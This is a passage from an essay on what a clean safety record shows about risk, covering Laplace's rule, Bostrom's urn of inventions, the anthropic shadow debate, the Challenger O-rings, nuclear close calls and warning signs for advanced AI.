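The choice of scale matters as much as the shape of the prior. Suppose a quantity has grown safely from 1 to 64 and could reach 1,024, and the initial probability that a danger begins somewhere in that range was 50%. On a scale of doublings, the quantity has covered six of the ten steps. If the threshold was equally likely to fall in any step, the probability of the danger is now 29%. On an ordinary scale, the quantity has covered only 6% of the distance, and if the threshold was equally likely to fall in any unit, the probability is still 48%. People who disagree about whether a record is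 long may be using different scales.

It also matters whether each quiet period tests something new. Falk and colleagues consider a searcher who forgets which drawers she has opened and may open the same one again. As she searches without success, she has less reason to hope that the object is in any of the drawers, and less reason to hope that it is in the next one she opens. The same would be true of the danger from a dam whose water stays at one level. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the dam is unsound, and that an unsound dam has a 10% chance of failing in any year. Six quiet years would lower the chance that it is unsound to 35%, and the risk of failure in the next year from 5% to 3.5%. If the water had instead risen past six new marks without a failure, the risk at the next mark might be higher than it was at the first. Anyone who cites a clean record should therefore say whether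 conditions were steady or changing.

### The urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing things to pulling balls out of an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. Nobody has yet pulled out a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom writes that "we have just been lucky" rather than careful.

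Bostrom's main illustration is the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need materials that are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Almost anyone could then have destroyed a city, and governments could hardly have kept the method secret or banned glass and metal.

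"Lucky" is a fair description given what people knew at the time, since nobody in 1933 could have ruled out an easy bomb, but it is harder to accept as a summary of the whole record. If one ball in a hundred were black, the chance of drawing 500 without a black one would be less than 1%, so the record is good evidence against an urn with many black balls if the draws are random. The record is also clean only because Bostrom defines a black ball as a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it. He points out that European ships and weapons could otherwise count as one for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Tasmania, who had not invented them.

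Bostrom stresses that people cannot put a ball back. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) recounts how the philosopher C. D. Broad worked out in 1918 what this means for Laplace's rule. Suppose the number of black balls in the urn is equally likely to be anything from none to all. After n white balls are drawn and not put back, the chance that the next is black is still 1/(n + 2), however large the urn is.

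At the dam, by contrast, the risk at the next mark rose. The reason is that the dam has at most one weak seam, so a safe mark only narrows down where it could be. The urn may hold a great many black balls, and each white one is evidence that it holds few. Bruno de Finetti found a general formula that covers both cases. Let A be the prior probability of no event in the first n + 1 trials, and B the prior probability of exactly one. If the trials are exchangeable, a single event is equally likely to come at any of the n + 1 positions, so the probability that it comes last is B/(n + 1). After n clean trials, the risk on the next is therefore

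[B/(n + 1)] ÷ [A + B/(n + 1)] = 1/[1 + (n + 1) × A/B]

Laplace's prior makes A and B equal, which gives 1/(n + 2). For the dam after six marks, A is 0.65 and B is 0.35, which gives 1/14, as before. So even when trials are exchangeable, a clean record doesn't necessarily make the next trial look safer. The next trial does look safer under Laplace's rule because the series could go on forever with the same unknown chance, whereas the dam has only ten marks.

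### What counts as one draw?

A toy model applies Laplace's rule to Bostrom's urn. If n draws have produced no black ball, the chance of at least one in the next m draws is m/(n + m + 1). The table gives four ways to count draws, with rough historical totals. The last row assumes that the world economy grows by 2% a year.

| What counts as one draw | Draws so far | Draws in the next century | Chance of a black ball |
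|---|---|---|---|
| One year, since farming began | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| One year, since 1750 | 250 | 100 | 28% |
| One year of one person's life, since 1750 | 620 billion | 1 trillion | 62% |
| $1 billion of economic output, since 1750 | 3.9 million | 38 million | 91% |

Choosing whether to count draws by years, people or money is a worse problem than choosing between days and years, which stops mattering once the record is long. Switching from years to days multiplies past and future draws by the same number, so it cancels out, but switching to people or money changes the ratio of future to past draws because population and output have grown. If invention keeps pace with the economy, most draws are still to come, and those made so far are a small sample of the total.

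Haldane's rule assigns half of the prior probability to "no black balls", which lowers all these figures. The risk over the next century falls to about 1 in 885 if we count years since 1750, and to about 1 in a trillion if we count years of people's lives. Nobody should believe the second figure. The uniform prior is again the cause, because it implies that a real danger would almost certainly have struck long ago.

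All four counts also assume that inventions are exchangeable. Zabell tests this by swapping two trials and checking whether the probability changes. Most people think it very unlikely that the sun will rise tomorrow but not the day after, and far less likely that it will not rise tomorrow but will the day after, so sunrises fail the test. Inventions fail it more plainly, because nobody would consider atomic bombs in the fifteenth century and the printing press in the twentieth as probable as the reverse.

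Inventions build on earlier ones, and later ones can release more energy or spread faster. This is a reason to think the risk per draw has risen, as it did for the chicken. The risk may not keep rising, because people also invent protections. Bostrom allows that a vulnerability can close when a good enough defence becomes affordable. We can't tell from the clean record which tendency is stronger.

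Most inventions, like the printing press in Alexander's reply to Cowen, could never have ended civilisation, so they probably should not count as trials. If a hundred major inventions count, Laplace's rule puts the risk from the next one at 1 in 102. If only five count because the rest seemed incapable of such damage beforehand, the risk is 1 in 7. A stricter count makes the trials more alike, as the rule requires, but leaves so few that the answer depends mostly on the prior.

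Bostrom's formal hypothesis is that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world gets much better at policing and global cooperation. This version describes a threshold instead of random draws. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

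Whether Bostrom is right about that depends on the prior and on how much of the range people have already covered. Someone who initially gives the hypothesis a 50% chance should lower that to 29% if they think people have passed six tenths of the places where the threshold might lie, but only to 47% if they think people have passed one tenth. Someone who starts at 5% should end at or below 5% in either case, and can reasonably be fairly confident that the hypothesis is false unless Bostrom gives them another reason to raise their prior.

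## Catastrophes that would leave no one to record them

The quiet nights were poor evidence for the villagers when the tiger could not cross the river or the watchman was asleep. Suppose instead that a tiger can come on any night, nobody could miss it, and it eats the whole village when it comes. Every surviving village will then have a clean record, however common tigers are.

This is an *observation selection effect*, in which the evidence is distorted because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. A traveller who asks about tigers only in inhabited villages will never meet anyone who has seen one, but he can't conclude from their answers that tigers are rare. People who study human extinction disagree about what the villagers themselves should conclude from being alive.

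### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this effect makes people underestimate natural dangers such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. In their simplest model, a catastrophe has probability P of happening in some past period, and observers survive it with probability Q. By Bayes' rule, the probability that survivors will find a catastrophe in their past is

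PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

In their example, the probability of a huge eruption (P) is 0.5 and the probability that anyone survives it (Q) is 0.1. Among 1,000 planets like Earth, an eruption would strike 500 and kill everyone on 450. That leaves 550 planets with observers, only 50 of which have an eruption in their past. An observer therefore has a probability of about 0.09 of finding an eruption in their planet's past, which is lower than the true figure of 0.5 by a factor of 5.5.

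The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. For events that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of the past that we could not have lived to see.

They suggest that the shadow may be visible in a chart of Earth's known impact craters by size and age, because no very large crater is recent. But this is weak support, since if very large impacts were simply rare, any short recent period would probably have none. Evidence from elsewhere is more useful. Astronomers can count exploding stars in other galaxies, where an explosion would not have killed us. The Moon keeps its craters much longer than Earth does, although scientists cannot yet date enough of them precisely.

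Selection could also make some catastrophes look more common than they are. Ćirković's earlier paper, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), discusses the asteroid that struck Earth about 65 million years ago. A much larger one might have ended the line that led to humans, and a much smaller one might not have cleared the way for it. If so, observers like us were bound to find such an impact in their past, even if such impacts are rare.

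### Other planets and a late Earth

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years does not show that events capable of sterilising the planet are very rare. Even if a cosmic disaster sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would still find themselves in a region that had been lucky so far. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore look for evidence that would exist whether or not Earth had been lucky.

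The other planets provide some evidence about such catastrophes. One hypothetical disaster would turn a planet into a black hole, and another would turn it into "strange matter", a dense substance that might convert any ordinary matter it touched. We know that neither has happened to the other planets in 4.6 billion years, because if either had, we would detect a planet's mass but see no planet there. The survival of stars more than ten billion years old strengthens the case, since stars would capture stray black holes or lumps of strange matter more readily than planets would.

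This evidence doesn't help with vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a state of lower energy. It would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, so nobody could see it destroy another planet and survive. Tegmark and Bostrom instead use the date of Earth's formation. If vacuum decay destroys regions of space at random, on average once every τ years, the chance that a region is still intact at time t is e^(−t/τ). If τ is short, few regions last long, so nearly all observers live on planets that formed early. Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

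If sterilising events happened more often than once per 1.1 billion years on average, fewer than one observer in a thousand would find that their planet had formed as late as ours. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that the rate is no higher than that. At 95% confidence, the limit is one event per 2.5 billion years. The calculation relies on a model of when habitable planets formed, but they expect a better model to change the result only by a factor of order one.

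Tegmark and Bostrom then apply their limit to particle accelerators, which some people feared might set off one of these disasters. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees had answered that cosmic rays strike the Earth and the Moon with more energy than any accelerator could produce, and both have survived. Ćirković and colleagues object that nobody would be around to make this argument if they hadn't. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit avoids the objection. A safety report for the Brookhaven accelerator in New York had estimated that nature would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. If nature does so less than once in a billion years, the risk from accelerators is below one in a trillion per year.

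We have that reassurance only because the same kind of event was already happening in nature. Tegmark and Bostrom state that their limit does not generally cover disasters, such as nuclear annihilation or engineered microorganisms, that become possible only after people develop certain technologies.

### Two hundred thousand years of survival

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimate the risk to humanity from all natural causes together, including unknown ones. They assume a constant rate of extinction, μ, so the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 per year, the probability of lasting that long is about one in a million, so they treat higher rates as almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000 it is about one in ten, so they rule out rates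 above this second bound with modest confidence. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the second bound to 1 in 870,000.

The rule of three gives 3/200,000, or about 1 in 67,000, for the shorter record. The calculation is much the same, and the bounds differ mainly in how unlikely a rate must make the record before one rejects that rate.

To test for selection bias, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose that humans had to take some further step, such as developing language or science, before they could study their own past. Only a species that survives until that step can ask how long it has survived. If the step happens by chance at a constant rate, the bias is small. Even when the step is extremely unlikely in any given year, the 1 in 14,000 bound rises by a factor of only about 1.2, and the 1 in 87,000 bound by a factor of less than 2.

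The bias is small because a high risk of extinction would leave observers with short histories. If species like ours usually died out within about 1,000 years, the few that developed science would have done so unusually quickly. Their scientists would typically find a history of about 1,000 years, whereas ours find one of 200,000.

This reasoning fails if science always takes a fixed time to develop, say 195,000 years. Then every species that can study its past will find that it has survived at least that long, whatever the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible because cultural change involves a good deal of chance. They point out that some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This shows that some steps could come early, although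 many more steps separate stone tools from science.

The comparison with other animals is more convincing, because their survival had much less to do with whether humans would exist to study them. One of the higher fossil estimates of the mammal extinction rate is 1.8 per million species per year, or a yearly chance of about 1 in 556,000 for each species. That is well below both bounds from the 200,000-year record, though somewhat above the 1 in 870,000 from the genus *Homo*. The fossil record also contains only 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. If selection had badly distorted the human record, we might expect our relatives and other mammals to have died out much faster than they did.

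### The firing squad

A thought experiment from the philosopher John Leslie tests whether survival is evidence. A prisoner faces a firing squad, hears the shots and survives. Suppose he knows that the prison has two squads, one with two marksmen and one with five, and that each was equally likely to be on duty. Every marksman misses one time in ten, independently of the others. He had a 1 in 100 chance of surviving the small squad and a 1 in 100,000 chance of surviving the large one, so he should think he is 1,000 times as likely to have faced the small squad as the large one.

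His survival can favour one squad over the other even though he could not have observed anything else. If it couldn't, he would have to go on thinking that the two squads were equally likely, which is plainly wrong. An observation can therefore be good evidence even if the person making it could not have lived to observe the alternative.

The prisoner's case is a serious problem for the claim that four billion years of survival can't be evidence against frequent disasters. The claim might still hold, though, because the prisoner existed before the shots and could have worked out his chances in advance, whereas no human existed before the past four billion years to do the same.

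### Jack, Jill and a dog

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this difference doesn't matter. He imagines a series of generations on Earth. Before each one, there is an unknown chance P of an eruption, and life survives each eruption with a known probability Q. Jack lives in a late generation and finds that eruptions have come before a fraction f of the generations so far. Thomas argues in steps that he should think P is close to f:

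1. Someone who tosses a coin of unknown bias many times should come to think that the chance of heads is close to the fraction of heads.
2. Suppose his dog has some chance of barking whenever the coin lands heads, and it happens never to bark. Once he has counted the heads, the dog's silence gives him no more information about the coin, because the chance of silence depends only on the number of heads and the dog's habits.
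3. Jill lives on Mars, where there is no danger, and studies the history of Earth. For her, an eruption is like heads and a fatal eruption is like a bark, so she should reason as the coin tosser does.
4. Jack and Jill can know all the same facts about Earth's history. The main difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and neither fact is more probable on one value of P than on another.
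5. Jack should therefore agree with Jill that P is close to f.

Ćirković and colleagues calculated correctly that survivors would find too few eruptions in their past if P were 0.5. But Jack doesn't know P and has to infer it from what he found, and the factor of 5.5 doesn't answer that question.

Suppose Jack finds one eruption in eleven periods, that Q is 0.1, and that P must be either 1/2 or 1/11. Life is about 281 times as likely to survive all eleven periods if P is 1/11. Given that it has survived, finding exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times as likely if P is 1/2. The argument for the anthropic shadow uses this second comparison, which favours the higher rate. But Jack has to use both, and 281 divided by 3.9 is 72, so his evidence favours the lower rate by 72 to 1. Q cancels out of this ratio, so one head in eleven tosses favours a coin with a 1/11 chance of heads over a fair one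 by the same amount.

Thomas compares the mistake with ignoring how common a disease is when interpreting a test for it. He finds a similar mistake in the bias test by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. They took it as given that humans had survived long enough to become observers and asked what the rest of the record added. But surviving that long is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. When Thomas includes that evidence, he gets the original bounds, even if science takes a fixed time to develop.

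He treats Tegmark and Bostrom's calculation the same way. If we count the survival of our region for 13.7 billion years as ordinary evidence, the upper limit at 95% confidence is one sterilising event per 4.5 billion years instead of one per 2.5 billion. The two sides' limits on vacuum decay therefore differ by less than a factor of two, and both sides find the risk from accelerators negligible.

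In a comment on Rose's forum post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), which shares the paper's title, Will Howard described a game that he thought was a counterexample. A player draws balls from a jar, with replacement, and dies if one is red. Anyone who survives many draws will conclude that red balls are rare, even if the jar contains many, so the game seems to have a built-in bias.

If 1,000 players have jars that are half red and another 1,000 have jars that are a tenth red, about 125 of the first group and 729 of the second survive three draws. All the survivors have seen the same three safe draws, so each should put the chance of having a half-red jar at about 15%, which is also the proportion of survivors who have one. Those 15% underestimate their danger, but the survivors as a group do not. Howard simulated his own game, found that the ordinary calculation gave the best strategy,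 and withdrew the objection.

### Many planets

Step 3 of Thomas's argument is the easiest to dispute. The number of people who will ever live depends on the eruptions but not on the coin, and some rules for reasoning about one's own existence make that number relevant.

According to the *self-sampling assumption*, a person should reason as if she were picked at random from all the observers who ever exist, or from a narrower group called a reference class. This favours worlds with few people, because each person makes up a larger share of a small population. It leads to the Doomsday Argument that humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise think. The *self-indication assumption* adds that a person's existence favours worlds with more observers, which cancels that effect.

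Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and objective chance*, starts instead from the ordinary case, in which you know who and where you are. If you also know that a coin is fair, you should give heads a probability of one half unless you have evidence about how it landed. What you should think if you had forgotten everything about yourself is a much stranger question, and the answer should follow from the ordinary case. This rule is attractive because you don't have to estimate the world's future population to assign a probability to a coin toss.

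With only one planet, the choice between the two assumptions often makes no difference. In the discussion under Rose's post, the user trammell considered a world that lasts at most two years. The risk of extinction at the end of the first year is either 1/2 or 1/10, with equal probability. For someone alive in the second year, both assumptions lower the probability that the risk was 1/2 from 50% to 5/14, or about 36%. The result would be the same if the event that didn't happen were rain instead of extinction.

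Lukas Finnveden replied that the two assumptions give different answers if there are more planets. With two planets that share the same level of risk, self-indication still gives 36%, but self-sampling gives 38.5%. The gap is small in his example because people also live on both planets in the first year. If there are very many planets, and observers appear only after the dangerous period, the anthropic shadow applies fully. Some planets will have observers at either level of risk, so a person who reasons as if she were picked at random from those observers learns nothing about the risk from being one of them, and her estimate stays at 50%.

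The firing squad example suggests that this reasoning is wrong. Suppose a million prisoners each face a squad, and the squads all have two marksmen or all have five. About 10,000 prisoners will survive in the first case and about ten in the second, so there will almost certainly be survivors either way. A survivor will be confident that the squads were small if he thinks of himself as a random pick from all the prisoners, but he will have no idea which size they were if he thinks of himself as a random pick from the survivors. The first way of thinking is clearly better, because he was a prisoner before he was a survivor.

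Nobody was an observer before the Earth survived, so we can't give the same reply, and a determined supporter of self-sampling can keep the shadow. But she then has to accept the Doomsday Argument too, which is a serious drawback, unless she chooses her reference class carefully to avoid it. Toby Crisford, who had already defended the ordinary estimate in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, thought the shadow could technically be saved in this way, but only with a strange reference class that is hard to define. Thomas's conclusion is more plausible, but it depends on rejecting self-sampling, at least when there are many planets.

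Alexey Turchin and two anonymous coauthors still defend the anthropic shadow. They accept that self-indication favours worlds with safer planets, but argue that some danger may be common to every planet that could produce observers. They also worry that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, and that a small human action could therefore set it off. Their main example is a climate tipping point beyond which Earth would become too hot for people to survive.

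Other researchers had argued that life flourished in the very warm climate of about 100 million years ago, so that temperature cannot have been high enough to start runaway warming. Turchin and his coauthors call this survivorship bias. But if the tipping point is at a fixed temperature, the Earth cannot have passed it safely by luck, so a safe period above some temperature rules out a tipping point below it, even though only survivors can look back at the record. Their argument that the present speed of warming may be unprecedented is stronger. If it is, the earlier warm period is a poor guide because the Earth did not go through such rapid change then, which is a different problem from survivorship bias.

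### When the danger is new

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limit their bounds to risks that have stayed constant or declined over human history, so the bounds don't cover new dangers from technology. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, his lower figure implies a 1 in 3,000 risk of extinction that year, more than four times the researchers' most cautious bound. Humanity's 200,000 years of survival are no evidence against that estimate, because for nearly all of that time there were no nuclear weapons.

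An old record can still help when technology makes a natural danger worse. If a natural disease now has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of wiping out humanity, then modern conditions, such as air travel, must have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 if the bound from the whole genus *Homo* is right. This comparison is not possible for a danger that did not exist before.

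Whether the anthropic shadow is real makes little difference to the estimated risk from a danger that is only ten years old. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new technology carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, and a 50% chance that it carries none. If the danger is real, humanity still has about a 90% chance of surviving the ten years, so there is little survivorship bias. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, the probability that the danger is real falls from 50% to 47.5%. If the shadow makes survival uninformative, the probability stays at 50%. If the danger can strike only after passing some threshold, there may have been no exposure in those ten years, and then the probability is 50% on either view.

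## Near misses, warning signs and tests made in advance

Many catastrophes have a *precursor*, a lesser event or measurable change that should come first if the danger is real. People can look for it while the record of the catastrophe itself is still clean. The reply about the rock assumes that people would notice runaway self-improvement only once it happened.

The villagers learned nothing from their quiet nights because any tiger would have been stuck across the river, but they could have rowed over to look for tracks. Suppose they would find tracks 90% of the time if there is a tiger, and 10% of the time if there isn't, because they might mistake a large dog's tracks for a tiger's. If they find none, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, and the probability of a tiger falls from 50% to 10%.

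The absence of a precursor is good evidence of safety only if the precursor would be likely if the danger were real and much less likely if it were not. If the ground is so hard that a tiger hardly ever leaves tracks, the villagers learn little from finding none, even if finding some would almost prove that a tiger was there.

### The seals on the space shuttle

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped past the pair of rubber rings meant to seal a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given launch ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the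 managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

All 24 earlier flights had returned safely, but that record could hardly settle who was right. It had a 79% chance of occurring if the risk per flight was 1 in 100 and was almost certain if the risk was 1 in 100,000, so the likelihood ratio was about 0.79. But Feynman pointed out that if the risk was not so small, flights should also show troubles and near failures, and they had.

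The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. Inspectors first found erosion after the second flight, in November 1981. It was the worst ever found on a main O-ring in that type of joint, yet nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next flight. As more damage turned up, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount they considered acceptable.

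Officials even took the damage as a sign of safety. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials said there was "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that if a bridge's beam cracks a third of the way through under the load it was designed to carry, the bridge has no safety factor, because its design has already failed.

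Each eroded ring that held was evidence, though weak, that eroded rings hold. Ten such rings would still be compatible with a 26% chance of failure on the next one, by the same 95% standard as the rule of three. Even that bound applies only if the next flight is like the others, and the erosion varied from flight to flight for reasons nobody understood. NASA had a formula for predicting the erosion, but some of the measurements it was based on were twice the predicted value and others were half. Challenger then took off on a much colder morning than any earlier shuttle, and cold rubber seals a gap more slowly.

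The warning signs began before the first flight. In 1977 a pressure test showed that the joint opened slightly when it should have closed. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. In a 1979 memo, he warned that the same movement could pull the second ring away from its surface, so the backup might fail for the same reason as the main ring. NASA continued to list the second ring as a backup until December 1982.

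NASA kept the record of the shuttle's main engines clean partly by changing what counted as a failure. Turbine blades had cracked in tests. The Federal Aviation Administration treats a cracked blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only blades that broke completely, and by that definition no engine had failed. Feynman accepted that this might be safe if cracks always grew slowly enough, but he asked how well anyone knew that they did.

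Precursors can also be reassuring if they become less frequent. The engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, but 13 of them came in the first half. Feynman thought many of the early faults were probably design errors that engineers had since fixed. He guessed there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, or a risk of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. This was much lower than the early record suggested, but still much higher than the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000.

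### Nuclear close calls

Nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other, but they have come close. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its captain wanted to fire the torpedo, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a training exercise as a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars and found no sign of one. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

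Some people think this history shows how fragile the peace was, and others think it shows that the safeguards worked. The annual risk of war from close calls is the number of close calls per year multiplied by the chance that a close call ends in war. Learning of a close call that ended safely should raise a person's estimate of how often close calls happen and lower their estimate of the chance that one ends in war.

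Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that the safeguards are poor, so that one serious false alarm in five would lead to war, and a 50% chance that they are good, so that only one in a hundred would. She also thinks such alarms happen about once in fifty years, which puts the risk of war at 1 in 476 per year. Then she learns that six alarms occurred in forty years and all ended safely. The probability that the safeguards are poor falls to 22%, which halves the average chance that an alarm leads to war. But alarms are 7.5 times as common as she thought, so her estimate of the risk rises to about 1 in 130 per year.

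A man who shared her doubts about the safeguards but already knew how often the alarms happened would have started at 1 in 63. Learning that all six ended safely would lower his estimate to 1 in 130, the same as hers. The public mostly got the more worrying kind of news. Petrov's story didn't come out until the 1990s, and the submarine's wasn't widely known until 2002, so there may well be other stories that nobody has told.

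The 1979 false alarm is better evidence than the 1983 one that the next will end safely. In 1979 officers could check the warning against independent radars, which were there for that purpose. In 1983 much depended on one man's judgement, and another officer might have passed the warning on.

Close calls also let us estimate the rate of an event that has never happened. If a fault has to get past three independent safeguards, and each stops nine faults in ten, then out of 1,000 faults about 100 will pass the first, ten will pass the second and one will pass the third. Someone who counts the faults that pass the first and second safeguards can estimate how many will pass the third without waiting for a disaster. The calculation resembles the one for AI agents that failed at every milestone, and it goes wrong in the same way if the chances are not independent. The shuttle's two rings were not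 independent safeguards, because the joint's movement threatened both at once.

### Smoke without an alarm

NASA's engineers had good evidence about the joint for years, but it was not enough to ground the shuttle. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that something similar would happen with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. He expected signs of its approach but thought people would never agree on what they meant.

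Yudkowsky starts with a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but five out of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Each student was apparently trying to look calm while checking whether the others were worried. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door. The alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

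This claim is about agreement, and it can hold even when there is plenty of evidence. Yudkowsky also makes the stronger claim that, until very late, the evidence itself looks much the same whether a breakthrough is near or far. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

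The examples show that even the best-placed experts can be badly wrong about timing. They don't show how often experts are wrong, because Yudkowsky picked them for the size of the error, and he grants that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. A commenter on the essay gave a pure example of a process with no warning signs. If you roll a twenty-sided die until you get a 1, you should expect to need twenty more rolls before every roll, including the last.

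Fermi's reactor was not like the die. In a pile of uranium too small to sustain a reaction, each neutron leads on average to k new ones, where k is less than 1. One starting neutron therefore produces a total of

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

neutrons, counting itself. That is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Fermi's team measured the neutrons as they added layers to the pile in late 1942, and used the trend to predict which layer would start a self-sustaining reaction. The fact that no pile had yet sustained a reaction said almost nothing about the next layer, but the neutron counts said a great deal.

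Yudkowsky accepts that by the last three months Fermi could see what was coming, but he argues that people outside the project could not, because the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, and everyone else judges by what they know themselves. So a precursor may exist and be easy to measure, while the public has almost no chance of detecting it.

He also tells of a conference where several famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do in the next two years. After a silence, the panel named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any, and a score of 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score on the schemas at the time was between 50 and 60%, and within months a paper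 reported about 70%.

Most arguments about clean records would be better if people said in advance what they don't expect to see. If it then doesn't happen, their view has passed a test. People who expect runaway self-improvement can make a similar prediction by naming something that would have to happen first.

Yudkowsky's other evidence is a survey of 352 researchers. They gave a 50% chance that within 121 years machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. A random subset was asked about every task instead, and gave a 50% chance within 44 years. He concludes that neither figure came from a real model of progress. A commenter pointed out that the people asked about occupations had first estimated dates for a series of increasingly difficult ones, and may have pushed the last date back to be consistent. That would explain some of the gap, but it doesn't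 make the answers seem more carefully considered.

Even when a sign is named in advance, people may disagree about what it means when it appears. Some people had named the game of Go as one of the last things AI would master before AGI, but when the program AlphaGo mastered it, anyone could say that Go had turned out to be easier than it looked. Yudkowsky predicted that some researchers would take AGI seriously only once an AI seemed smart in conversation, and he thought that such an AI would already be AGI. After ChatGPT appeared, a reader said it did seem smart in conversation and asked whether it was AGI or his own perception was wrong.

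Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, replied that real fire alarms don't work the way Yudkowsky describes. People often ignore them, and participants in one experiment kept filling out questionnaires while the alarm rang. When alarms do help, they help in smaller ways. An alarm is easier to cite than a private hunch, it gives cautious people an excuse to leave, and it carries some authority. Warnings about AI can do each of these things to some extent, even without a single moment that convinces everyone.

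A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, the forum version of Grace's essay, objected that Covid-19, Challenger and Chernobyl refuted her. These cases do show that warnings often fail, but the shuttle's history fits her account fairly well. Objections to the booster joint led NASA and Thiokol to fit larger O-rings and thicker shims, the thin metal strips that tighten the joint, but these changes were not enough to prevent the disaster.

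Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay proposed making an alarm by choosing a somewhat arbitrary advance in AI and training people to act when it arrives, since people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. Another reader suggested asking researchers what would alarm them, and how much warning it would give. AI companies now set their own thresholds of this kind, but it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, agreed with the AI company Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

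### The volcano watchers

In a parable by Scott Alexander, the queen of an island appoints scholars to watch for signs that its volcano, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year, is about to erupt. Some honestly try to read the signs, and she punishes them when they raise false alarms. Others secretly consult a rock inscribed with the words "The volcano is not erupting" and always tell her that all is well, so she promotes them. After five hundred years, only the followers of the rock are left. When the lava looks strange and the earth shakes, they reassure the new queen, and the eruption kills everyone.

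The rock's message is correct in 99.9% of years, but it is the same whether or not the volcano is about to erupt. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and a queen who hears it should still put the risk at 1 in 1,000. Suppose an honest scholar raises the alarm in 80% of years with an eruption and 5% of years without one. He is wrong about fifty times as often as the rock, and more than 98% of his alarms are false. But his alarm raises the probability of an eruption to about 1 in 63, and his silence lowers it to about 1 in 4,700.

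Alexander adds that consulting more experts can make things worse. If the queen starts out 99.9% sure and hears the same reassurance from several scholars, she may become 99.999% sure, but she has learned nothing from them if they all got it from the rock.

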